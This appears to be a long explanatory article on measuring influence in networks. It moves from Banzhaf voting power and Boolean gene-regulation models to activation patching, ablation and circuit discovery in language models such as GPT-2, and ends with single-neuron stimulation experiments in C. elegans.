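However, the board's real threshold seems to have been higher. The county charter capped Hempstead at half of the total vote. Judge Geiler (1968), in *Franklin v. Mandeville*, says that Hempstead's supervisors could not cast their surplus votes, but the county still included those votes in the total when calculating a majority. By the usual account, Hempstead was due 24 votes under the earlier allocation and could cast 18, so a motion needed 19 of a nominal 36. At a threshold of 19, the influences are 15/32, 15/32, 9/32, 9/32, 1/32 and 1/32. Every member has some power, and Oyster Bay has as much influence with three votes as North Hempstead has with seven. Banzhaf's method was sound, but his claim that half the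 members had no power depended on the wrong threshold.

The board's later history also shows that different weights can produce the same behaviour. In 1962 the weights were 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, with a threshold of 63. In 1972 the board replaced them with 35, 35, 32, 23, 3 and 2, and a threshold of 71. The same combinations of members could pass a motion under both sets of weights, so the members' influences did not change. Spatt recounts that opponents of the 1972 plan called it a "warmed over version" of the old one, which was accurate for these majority votes.

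### Which states should the experimenter use?

The influences calculated so far are for inputs that are each on half the time, independently of the others. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (2026) also considers inputs that are on with some other probability. For the six-input unit, changing this probability can affect the influences as much as changing the threshold.

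| Threshold | Chance each input is on | Influence of each 9 | Influence of the 7 | Influence of the 3 | Influence of each 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 17 | 10% | 0.122 | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 17 | 90% | 0.181 | 0.180 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 19 | 50% | 0.469 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.031 |

With a threshold of 17, an input with weight 9 has 2.5 times the influence of the input with weight 7 if inputs are usually off, but almost the same influence if they are usually on. When inputs are usually on, an experimenter who sampled 1,000 states would have about a 20% chance of missing the effect of any given input with a small weight.

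Some New York counties still use Banzhaf's method, which assumes that each member votes by tossing a coin. De Raaij and colleagues found that this assumption has odd consequences in Ontario County, where some motions need three-quarters of the vote. With coin tosses, about half the votes are usually yes, so one member is rarely decisive. Matching the town of Victor's influence to its 14.1% of the population required giving it 26.5% of the votes, enough to veto such motions alone. De Raaij and colleagues propose assuming instead that each member votes yes with a probability equal to the required share. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* tested the coin-toss assumption against election results and rejected it. In a neural network, an experimenter can use recorded activity instead of coin tosses, but the resulting graph describes only the kinds of input in the recording.

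Including states that the network never revisits can also change the graph. Mo and Bassler (2026), in *State-space symmetry in Boolean network ensembles*, give an example with three nodes. At each step, A turns on if it was off and B was on, B copies A, and C turns on if A and B differed. Only three of the eight possible states ever recur: one with everything off, which repeats forever, and two that alternate. Over all eight states, flipping A changes A's own next value half the time. In the all-off state it never does. (Mo and Bassler use "node-flip" for something else, which is swapping the labels "on" and "off" for a node throughout the network.)

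One step may also be too short to see the full effect. Flipping A in the all-off state turns on B and C at the next step, and the network then alternates between the other two recurring states and never returns to rest. A one-step graph includes the changes in B and C but doesn't show this lasting alternation. It can still roughly indicate whether disturbances spread, because the influences leaving a unit add up to the average number of units its flip changes at the next step. *Transient chaotic dimensionality expansion by recurrent networks* uses a similar count. If each flip causes fewer than one further flip on average, disturbances tend to die out.

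### When single flips find nothing

Suppose the threshold is again 16 and the first three inputs are always equal. When all three are on, flipping one leaves two on, and the unit still fires. When all three are off, flipping one adds at most 9, which isn't enough to make the unit fire. The last three inputs never matter, so flipping any one input has an influence of zero and the graph is empty. But flipping any two of the first three inputs always changes the output.

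Raising the threshold to 17 restores part of the graph. Turning off one 9 now changes the output, but only when all the small inputs are off, so each 9 has an influence of 1/16. The 7 still has none, because the two 9s reach the threshold without it.

The unit depends on the three inputs, even though the zeros correctly show that no single one of them is necessary. Flipping one input also creates a pattern that never occurs in normal use. If a single earlier unit drives all three inputs, flipping that unit produces a normal pattern and reveals the dependence. Ablation also misses this kind of dependence when one part of a language model compensates for the loss of another.

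Flipping one unit at a time can also overstate how much that unit matters. Suppose a unit fires when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Flipping either input always changes the output, so each has an influence of 1, but flipping both together never changes it. If the two inputs are always equal, the unit never fires, and a constant could replace it. Deleting only one weight from a cancelling pair is misleading for the same reason.

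Testing every pair would address both problems, but a network of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Pairs may not be enough, since a majority vote among five identical inputs changes only when at least three of them flip. A faster option is to find units whose recorded activities rise and fall together and flip them as a group. Correlation doesn't prove that these units influence anything, but it suggests which groups are worth testing.

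*Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) extends the Banzhaf index to sets of inputs. It also includes an interaction index for pairs, which takes the effect of turning on both inputs and subtracts the sum of their separate effects. At a threshold of 16, either 9 is enough when the 7 is on (−1), but both are needed when the 7 is off (+1). If the 7 is on half the time, the index averages to zero, which suggests that the 9s don't interact. Reporting results separately for the 7 on and the 7 off would show the interaction.

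### The effective graph of a gene network

Biologists often model gene regulation with Boolean networks, in which each gene is on or off and a logic table gives its next state for every combination of its inputs. Gates, Correia and colleagues (2021), in *The effective graph reveals redundancy, canalization, and control pathways in biochemical regulation*, argue that the wiring of such a model doesn't show how much more some interactions matter than others. In 78 published models, they compared the wiring with an "effective graph", whose edges show how much each input contributes to the gene's next state.

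Correia, Gates and colleagues (2018), in *CANA*, explain how to calculate an input's effectiveness. For each row of a gene's logic table, a program finds every minimal set of inputs whose values determine the outcome, meaning that no input in the set can be left out. An input's score for that row is the fraction of these sets that include it, and its effectiveness is its average score over all rows. The program therefore computes the effective graph from the logic tables, without flipping any units.

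One example is a model of flower development in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. In the model, four genes feed into one called TFL1, which turns on only if EMF1 is on and both LFY and AP1 are off. Flipping the fourth gene, AP2, does not change TFL1 in any state, so its edge disappears.

Flipping LFY changes TFL1 only when EMF1 is on and AP1 is off, so its influence over all states is 1/4. Its effectiveness in the effective graph is 5/12. The two differ because several inputs can keep TFL1 off at the same time. When EMF1, LFY and AP1 are all on, flipping either LFY or AP1 alone changes nothing, so a flip test counts neither, while the effective graph assigns each a half. When every state is equally likely, both methods find the same edges but assign them different strengths.

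This sharing of credit helps with the redundant inputs in the threshold example. When all three large inputs are on, any two are enough to determine the outcome. Each input belongs to two of the three pairs, so it scores 2/3, even though flipping it alone doesn't change the outcome. However, a logic table doubles in length with every additional input, which is manageable for a gene with ten regulators but impossible for a language model's unit with thousands of inputs.

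*Effective connectivity determines the critical dynamics of biochemical networks* applied the method to 63 models. It uses "effective connectivity" for the average number of inputs needed to settle a gene's next state. That number was about 1.5 even for genes with ten or more inputs, and none reached 3. A low average doesn't prove the paper's conclusion that such genes never need more than three regulators. For example, a gene that turns on only when all ten of its inputs are on has an average of 1.01, because in 1,023 of the 1,024 rows of its table, a single input is enough to keep it off. The average also counts every row equally, although many rows may describe states the cell never enters.

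The figures do show that a few inputs settle the outcome in most rows. Correia and colleagues report that this average is better than the number of wired inputs at predicting whether disturbances in a network die out or spread. Gates and Luis Rocha also found that wiring alone is a poor guide to which genes can steer a network. According to *Control of Complex Networks*, an article from CNetS, a research centre at Indiana University, methods that used only the wiring sometimes picked too few genes and sometimes too many.

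### Units with a range of values

Most artificial units have a continuous range of activations, so an experimenter must decide what counts as a flip. Some units are close to two-valued in practice. *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) gives conditions under which a tanh unit, whose output lies between −1 and 1, works as a one-bit memory with a low range and a high range. Flipping such a unit means replacing its activation with a typical value from the other range. The experimenter can then count how often other units switch ranges or measure how far they move. When activations don't fall into two groups, the result can depend on which replacement value the experimenter chooses, as it does in activation patching.

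Gradients take less computation than flipping units, but they describe only the effects of very small changes. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015) defines the influence of one unit on another as a derivative. In a ReLU network, this derivative is the product of the weights along each path whose units are all active, summed over all such paths. One backward pass gives the derivatives of an output with respect to every unit, while flipping requires a separate test for each unit.

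For example, a unit that computes tanh(5x) is saturated at x = 1, meaning that its output, 0.9999, is close to its maximum. Its slope there is only 0.0009. Based on that slope, we would expect changing x to −1 to lower the output by about 0.002, but it falls by 2. ReLUs cause a similar problem. In the copying network with three features, when only feature 1 is on, output 2 has a slope of zero with respect to feature 2, yet switching feature 2 fully on raises that output to 0.5. The slope can also overstate the effect. The function x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1, but changing x to −1 leaves the output unchanged.

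Small gradients also make it harder to find the smallest input change that would alter a classifier's decision. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) looks for the input nearest to the original at which the classifier is exactly undecided between two classes. Its method first alters the network so that the gradients are usable and the network is undecided about the original input. It then changes the network back in small steps, updating the input at each step so that the network remains undecided about it.

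A recurrent network can follow exact Boolean logic even when its units don't. In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) trained a network with two tanh units to add binary numbers. At each step, the network receives one digit from each number, starting from the right, and must output a digit of the sum and remember whether to carry a 1. Anselmi trained it on all 256 sums of two four-bit numbers, and the training loss dropped to zero after 8,717 passes through them. He then tidied the weights by hand and proved that the resulting network adds numbers of any length without error.

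If h₁ and h₂ are the two activations, the recurrent weights contribute −0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂ to the next total of unit 1 and 3.5h₁ + 2.1875h₂ to that of unit 2. All four weights are non-zero, but the second expression is just −8.75 times the first. The network therefore remembers only one number,

Z = −0.4h₁ − 0.25h₂

which is close to 0 when there is no carry and about 0.25 when there is.

Flipping the sign of unit 2 makes the network carry a 2, which never happens in ordinary addition. Unit 2 looks like the obvious one to flip because it is clearly positive without a carry and clearly negative with one. When the network is at rest with no carry, h₁ is about −0.61 and h₂ is about 1. Changing the sign of h₂ alone raises Z to 0.49, roughly twice its value for a carry, because h₁ normally changes too and cancels part of the effect. If the next digits are all zeros, a real carry would make the network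 output 1 and then 0. After the flip, the network's published weights give 0 and then 1, the binary digits of 2 in the order the network produces them.

The gradient captures almost none of the flip's effect. It predicts that unit 2's next activation will fall from 0.998 to 0.984, but it falls to −0.67. Switching the carry on properly requires bringing Z to about 0.25. Setting h₂ to 0 instead of reversing its sign is enough, and the network then outputs 1 followed by 0, as it would with a real carry.

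## What do patching and ablation measure, and when do they mislead?

Patching and ablation measure how much an output changes when an experimenter overwrites one part of a running network. The result depends on the replacement value, the output measure, and how later layers respond. An attention head in a language model outputs a long list of numbers, and no single set of values is the natural "off" setting.

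Call the input x, the activation under test a, and the output measure m. The experimenter runs the model on x, then runs it again with some other value ã in place of a while everything downstream recomputes, and takes the difference:

Δ = m(x) − m(x, a → ã)

The methods differ in where ã comes from.

| Method | Replacement value ã |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of a over a set of inputs |
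| Resample ablation | the value of a on another input, usually a random one |
| Activation patching | the value of a on an input that differs from x in one chosen respect |

In language models, m is usually a logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus a wrong token's logit. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities.

Overwriting a component's output changes what every later component receives, while edge patching changes the input to only one of them. If that receiver reads the total z from the residual stream, and the sender contributed a to that total, the experimenter gives the receiver z − a + ã, where ã is the replacement for a. Path patching repeats this step along a chain of components, so that the change reaches the output only by the chosen route. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness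 Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. They list six choices that define an ablation, and no two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made all six the same way.

Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate all the effects at once:

m(x, a → ã) − m(x) ≈ (ã − a) · ∂m/∂a

Every number in the formula comes from one run on each of the two inputs and one backward pass. The estimate is unreliable wherever the gradient is misleading, for example at a saturated unit, so it works best as a first screen. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ranked neurons by the estimate and then ran the exact intervention on the top 300.

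### One task, several rankings

Researchers have tried these methods most often on a small task called indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-Inhibition heads use this information to steer attention away from "John", and Name Mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

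Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked all 144 heads in two ways. They gave each original prompt a corrupted partner with three different names, so that no name repeats. Noising runs the model on the original and gives one head its output from the partner. Denoising runs the model on the partner and gives one head its output from the original. Write Y₁₀ for the logit difference when the model runs on the original (1) and the head's output comes from the partner (0), and likewise for the other combinations. Then

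noising effect = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀

denoising effect = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

The two differ by Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀, which is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. It is zero if their contributions are additive.

In GPT-2, denoising and noising can rank the same head very differently. One Name Mover head has the largest denoising effect (2.575) but ranks only 12th by noising (0.294). A head that helps detect the repeated name ranks second by noising but has almost no denoising effect (0.020), because its contribution depends on other heads that also respond to a repeated name, and the partner prompt has no repeated name.

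Changing the partner prompt changes the ranking again. If the partner has the two names swapped instead of three different names, that second-ranked head and the three others of its type drop out of the top 26 by noising. A name still repeats after the swap, so these heads presumably output much the same thing on both prompts.

Noising finds the parts whose absence would hurt an intact run, while denoising finds the parts that can move a corrupted run towards the right answer by themselves, so neither ranking is more correct than the other. Running both takes little compute, and a large gap between a head's two scores is a sign that its effect depends on the rest of the network.

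The choice of output measure can also hide an effect. Suppose an ablation halves the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names on one prompt, from 2.6 to 1.3. If those are the only two candidates, the probability of the correct name falls by 14 percentage points, from 93% to 79%, and the model's answer doesn't change.

To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, meaning how closely it still matches the full model. The number of edges required depends on the faithfulness threshold, so a single edge count is hard to interpret without the full curve of faithfulness against edge count. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared a standard model with an adversarially trained one on indirect object identification (IOI). The standard model needed 4,000 edges to reach 90%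 faithfulness and 16,000 to reach 95%, while the adversarially trained model needed 1,000 and 2,000. The two models tied at 80 to 85%, and the standard model needed fewer edges at 70%.

Zero ablation can mislead because zero may be a value the component never takes. Yavuz selected 12 neurons (units in MLP layers) in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B for their effect on ten questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the logit difference by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The 12 individual effects added up almost exactly to the combined effect, and zeroing the same neurons cut the difference by 24% on ten new questions. These results met the usual standards for identifying a circuit for capitals.

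But replacing the same neurons' activations with their averages, or with their activations from other capital questions, had almost no effect. These activations barely vary: their typical size is 2.53 and their typical deviation is 0.12. Like the super weight in LLaMA-7B, the neurons supply a near-constant signal that the model needs, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry anything specific to a question. Mean and resample ablation leave such constants in place and remove only what varies across the chosen inputs. By running zero ablation alongside one of them, an experimenter can distinguish parts that carry information from those that supply a necessary constant.

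### When other parts make up the loss

A small effect doesn't always mean that a part does little. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave factual prompts to a seven-billion-parameter language model. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token, and then how far that logit fell when they resampled the layer's output. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also break later layers. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so its training had not exposed it to missing parts.

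Ablation can understate a head's importance when other heads compensate for its loss, and the Name Movers in GPT-2 are an extreme case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) removed the three main Name Movers, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

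As with redundant inputs to a threshold unit, the remedy is to intervene on several parts at once. To avoid testing every combination, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already gone. They rank the heads by

growth(u) = E(u | main heads removed) − E(u | main heads present)

where E is the size of the change in the model's output when head u goes. A dormant backup scores high. A head that never matters scores zero, and so does one that matters equally in both conditions.

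The ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score based on the intact model alone had an AUC of 0.665. Removing three other heads did similar damage but did not expose the backups. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Growth agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires knowing the main heads in advance.

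Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on after an ablation, although the word "repair" suggests that something does. Suppose an early unit adds 10 to a logit and a later unit always subtracts 30% of whatever the early one writes, for a total of 7. Deleting the early unit removes its 10 and also the 3 that the later unit was subtracting, so the logit falls by 7. To someone who expected a fall of 10, the later unit seems to have compensated for the deletion, although it has followed the same rule throughout.

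They tested this idea on true-or-false judgements in four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in those neurons step by step and measured what later units and directions contributed to the verdict. Within the normal range of activations, the contributions mostly followed a straight line:

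E(λ) = own + γλ

The dose λ is 1 in the intact model and −1 when the main neurons take their values from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, so those 52 directions opposed the main neurons even before any ablation.

The weights partly predict the size of the slope, which rose with the alignment between a main neuron's output weights and the later direction's input weights (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models). The evidence comes mainly from one task, and from directions that Ahmad and colleagues chose for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsity. Seven of ten testable heads in the IOI circuit also followed the line, all with negative slopes.

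Zero ablation has another weakness, which can be seen on the same scale. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which overshoots a full swap. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal the experimenter meant to delete. Setting the neuron to the midpoint, here 2, removes only the difference between the statements.

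### Patching along an unused direction

Patching can also mislead by creating an effect, rather than hiding one as self-repair does. An experimenter who thinks that a feature lies along one direction in a layer may patch only the activation's component along that direction. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) describes earlier work in which such a patch changed a model's behaviour through a direction that the model doesn't normally use, and still passed the usual checks.

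Two units are enough to reproduce this. Unit 1 is 1 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, but its outgoing weight is zero. Unit 2 has an outgoing weight of 5 but is always off. The pair is therefore always at (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and neither unit ever affects the output. Now patch from a Mary prompt into a John prompt along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2:

(−1, 0) + [v · (2, 0)] v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

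The patch switches on unit 2, and the output rises by 5. The diagonal appears to carry the answer because it combines a unit that tracks the name with one that can change the output.

Patching both units in full avoids the mistake, because moving from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) does not change the output. We can also check whether the patched state ever occurs naturally, and (0, 1) never does. Reading the weights rules out unit 1 as a cause, because its outgoing weight is zero.

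Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers contest the original claim. One difficulty is that many layers have directions that later layers ignore, and almost any direction an experimenter picks will overlap with some of them, so a disconnected part doesn't prove that a patch is misleading. A dormant part that the patch pushes outside its normal range is a stronger warning sign.

### What single patches leave open

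If patching head B moves a logit difference by 0.5, patching one head at a time generally can't show whether B would still have that effect after an earlier head A has changed, according to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026).

Summarise the two heads' outputs by one number each, a and b, and suppose that b depends on a through b = ma + c. Patching A moves the pair along that line, because B recomputes. Patching B moves it along the line a = a₀, where a₀ is A's normal value. The expression

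g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero on both lines. Two theories of how the output depends on a and b can therefore differ by any multiple of g and still make the same prediction for every single patch. They disagree only when both heads change and B lands off its usual line.

Single patches leave part of the function undetermined. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients. On each of the two lines that single patches test, it becomes a cubic in one variable, which has four. The lines share a point, so single patches fix 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of the 10 dimensions and leave 30% free. With five heads, they fix 16 of 56 dimensions and leave 71.4% free. These figures hold only for affine connections. Through a normalisation step, the simplest invisible term has degree five, and through a softmax or a gate, no polynomial term is invisible.

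Real activations scatter around such lines. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 screened runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In every run, single patches could in principle distinguish all cubic theories, but the evidence they gave was often weak. In 171 runs, the interaction g was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both layers were patched together, and in 180 runs this advantage was larger than for 95% of random directions. These figures describe what an experiment could detect if the interaction existed, so they don't show that the models contain it.

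To measure an interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues propose a four-point test. Let u and v be replacement outputs for A and B, and let 0 stand for a head's normal output:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

This calculation is the same as the one for the gap between noising and denoising, except that a second head takes the place of the rest of the model. If T is zero, B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. Patching B alone gives Y(0, v), but the first two terms need extra runs, one that forces both heads' outputs and one that changes A while holding B at its normal output. Fitting a cubic to single patches did not replace these runs. It predicted T with a typical error of 7.45 logits, while guessing zero was off by 0.010.

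Kadu and colleagues applied the test to S-Inhibition heads (A) and Name Movers (B). In the median run, T was 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect, although the largest value within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its size limits in all eight sentence templates. The planned comparison with control heads was unresolved because most of the control values were too close to numerical noise, so they still call the result exploratory.

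The heads may still depend on each other despite the small number, because forcing the Name Mover's output blocks the main way S-Inhibition heads affect it, by changing where it attends. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads recompute, they found much larger interactions. For example, removing one S-Inhibition head halved the harm done by two heads that push towards the wrong name, from 1.25 to 0.62 and from 0.83 to 0.41. The heads' outputs seem to combine almost additively at the end, but what each head writes depends heavily on the heads before it.

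Whole groups of heads can also interact strongly. In the same experiments, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the 26 in the circuit. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact and lower it when the circuit is ablated. A standard faithfulness test would miss this change of sign because it tests those heads only with the circuit intact.

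### Stored here or passing through?

Activation patching can show where a signal passes, but a component that only forwards the signal may look as important as the one that produces it. Suppose head A detects a request for a list, and head B copies A's result forward. Patching either head can restore the list, even though B's weights contain nothing about lists.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, move the intervention from activations to parameters. They start with a base model and a version of it with further training in following instructions. Keeping the input the same, they copy one component's weights from the trained version into the base model and measure how much of the gap this closes:

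E(c) = [F(base with c's trained weights) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

F is the similarity between an internal activation and a direction associated with following instructions. In the example, if the further training changed only head A, copying A's weights restores the signal, while copying B's has no effect. Exact tests on every neuron would take too long, so Sun, Zhang and their co-authors also approximate the effects by multiplying each weight's change by the gradient of F and adding up the products. Their results suggest that the signal originates in early layers, heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later parts turn it into text.

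The method requires two models and counts an ability as "stored" only in weights that differ between them. A head that further training did not change scores zero, even if the model would lose the ability without it. Two changed heads that work only as a pair can also each score zero, unless the experimenter copies both sets of weights together.

Ablating weights doesn't locate a source so easily. Khemais analyses the deletion of a direction u, of length 1, from a head's output matrix W, which becomes W(I − uuᵀ). If h(x) is the head's activation just before that matrix, the edit removes

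(Wu)(u · h(x))

from its output. This is a fixed direction multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Deleting u from the activation h(x) has exactly the same effect. For a single component, the weight edit is therefore an activation edit on every input, and it reveals no more about where the computation comes from.

The theory is more useful for explaining why patching and ablation disagree. Let β be a component's effect on the output per unit of activation, α its activation on the tested input, and α′ its activation on the donor input. Patching changes the output by β(α′ − α), and ablation changes it by −βα. Take two components, each with β = 1, α = −½ and α′ = 1. The output on the tested input is −1, and a positive output would mean a different answer. Patching either component adds 1.5 and flips the answer, while ablating either adds 0.5 and doesn't. Patching therefore makes each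 component look sufficient and ablation makes it look dispensable, even though no other component has compensated for the ablation.

Khemais found a similar mismatch in a small transformer trained to look up values by key, where a marker shows whether the key is in code. Patching one MLP layer flipped the answer 85% of the time, but with that layer's weights ablated, the network still answered 57% of the affected type of input correctly. In another of these networks, removing one direction from a head made the network decode plain keys on 93% of the tested inputs. Also removing directions from the MLP in the same block reversed the error, so that 97.7% of the time the network handled plain keys correctly and read coded ones literally. Ablating only the head would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about what the network does without the whole mechanism.

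### Can different circuits pass the same tests?

Patching a few neurons can often change which answer a model prefers. Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The models then preferred the intermediate answer (Simba, in this example) in 28 of 32 cases. Patching random neurons never did this.

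With 12 neurons there are only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to flip the preference in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model's confidence had been fairly low and in 4 of 13 where it had been higher, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

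In a further control, patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the model's preference for the right answer, typically between 85% and 92%. Part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the model rather than from information about "Simba", and a comparison with random neurons doesn't reveal this.

Whole circuits have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness strong when two circuits both perform nearly as well as the full model but share few edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that different sentence templates for IOI produce systematically different circuits. Such circuits may describe the same computation in different ways, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. To tell these cases apart,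 *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used tasks with a known decomposition, so it could trace differences between circuits to the method rather than the task.

Some circuits score well because of how they are tested. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, edited known circuits to make pairs of equal size. They compared each circuit's score on a standard faithfulness measure with how often it gave the full model's answer on new prompts. On IOI, the circuit that gave the model's answer less often scored higher in 6.1% of pairs with resampling, 24.7% with mean ablation and 19.5% with zero ablation. On a task about comparing years, this happened in 53.4% of pairs with zero ablation, which is slightly worse than choosing at random.

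The likely cause is that the ablations distort the inputs to the circuit's own parts, which keep computing. When Geng and colleagues restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 selected mistakes reversed. Their comparison somewhat favours resampling, because they also used resampling to decide which circuit was better. Still, the comparison supports scoring candidate circuits on held-out prompts and checking whether their ranking stays the same when the replacement value changes.

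Even a good circuit usually leaves something out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour and are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time. When two separate candidates both pass, the next experiment is to remove each one alone and then both together. If the behaviour persists when either is removed but disappears when both are, the model has two routes, and a description that includes only one is incomplete. If removing the second changes nothing after the first is removed, the second wasn't acting as a backup.

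## How well does a brain's wiring predict its signals?

A group at Princeton ran the single-flip experiment on a living animal, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, activating one neuron at a time and recording the others. The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Researchers have had its connectome, a map of the synapses through which its neurons signal to each other, since 1986. The connectome alone predicted the responses badly. Models that combined wiring with recordings, or with a task that the circuit has to perform, did much better.

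### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms whose neurons contain a light-sensitive protein, an indicator that glows brighter when the neuron is active, and a colour code that identifies each cell. They held a worm still, aimed a neuron-sized spot of light at one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and filmed the neurons in the worm's head. Every 30 seconds they targeted another neuron, chosen mostly at random.

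Using 113 worms, Randi and colleagues tested 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. They tested some pairs once and others as many as 59 times. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many pairs passed neither this test nor a separate one for reliably not responding, so 6% is a lower bound on the share of pairs in which the first neuron influences the second. Randi and colleagues call the 1,310 pairs "functionally connected", but they measured effective connectivity, which includes every route a signal can take between the two neurons.

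A synapse count covers only the direct route, so it can't be compared with such a measurement as it stands. In a linear network that settles to a steady state, the activities x satisfy x = Wx + u, where W holds the direct connections and u is the stimulation. If signals fade as they travel, the responses are

x = (I − W)⁻¹u = (I + W + W² + W³ + …)u

where W² covers the two-step paths, W³ the three-step paths, and so on. Suppose A excites B with strength 0.8, B excites C with strength 0.5, and A also inhibits C directly with strength −0.4. The indirect path contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which cancels the direct one, so stimulating A has no effect on C despite the synapse between them. Without that synapse, stimulating A would change C by 0.4.

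To compare wiring with signals fairly, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They used synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene expression to set its sign (excitatory or inhibitory). Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured responses. But over all pairs the R² was below zero, so the simulation did worse than assigning every pair the average response. Many directly wired pairs reliably failed to respond, and some pairs responded strongly where the simulation predicted almost no response.

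Some of these errors come from guessing the strengths and signs. The neuron AFD, for example, releases one chemical that can inhibit its partner AIY, but it excites AIY because it also releases a second chemical. Randi and colleagues then fitted the strengths and signs to their own measurements, without allowing any new connections. Agreement improved but stayed poor, so they looked for signals that don't travel through the wiring.

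### Signals outside the synapses

Neurons can also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons store in packets called dense-core vesicles. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein involved in releasing these packets. A smaller share of pairs responded in the mutants, and the responses matched the anatomy better, though still not well.

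The neuron RID is the clearest case. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. They have receptors for RID's neuropeptides but no direct synapse from RID. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons run through single contacts that appear in only one of four worm connectomes.

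A search of the whole dataset found 53 pairs that responded in normal worms and reliably did not in the mutants. That is 4% of the responding pairs, and probably an underestimate of wireless signalling, because the search would miss pairs with both a wired and a wireless route. But the 53 pairs may not all be direct wireless connections. *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the atlas, points out that a pair would also qualify if only one step of a longer chain were wireless.

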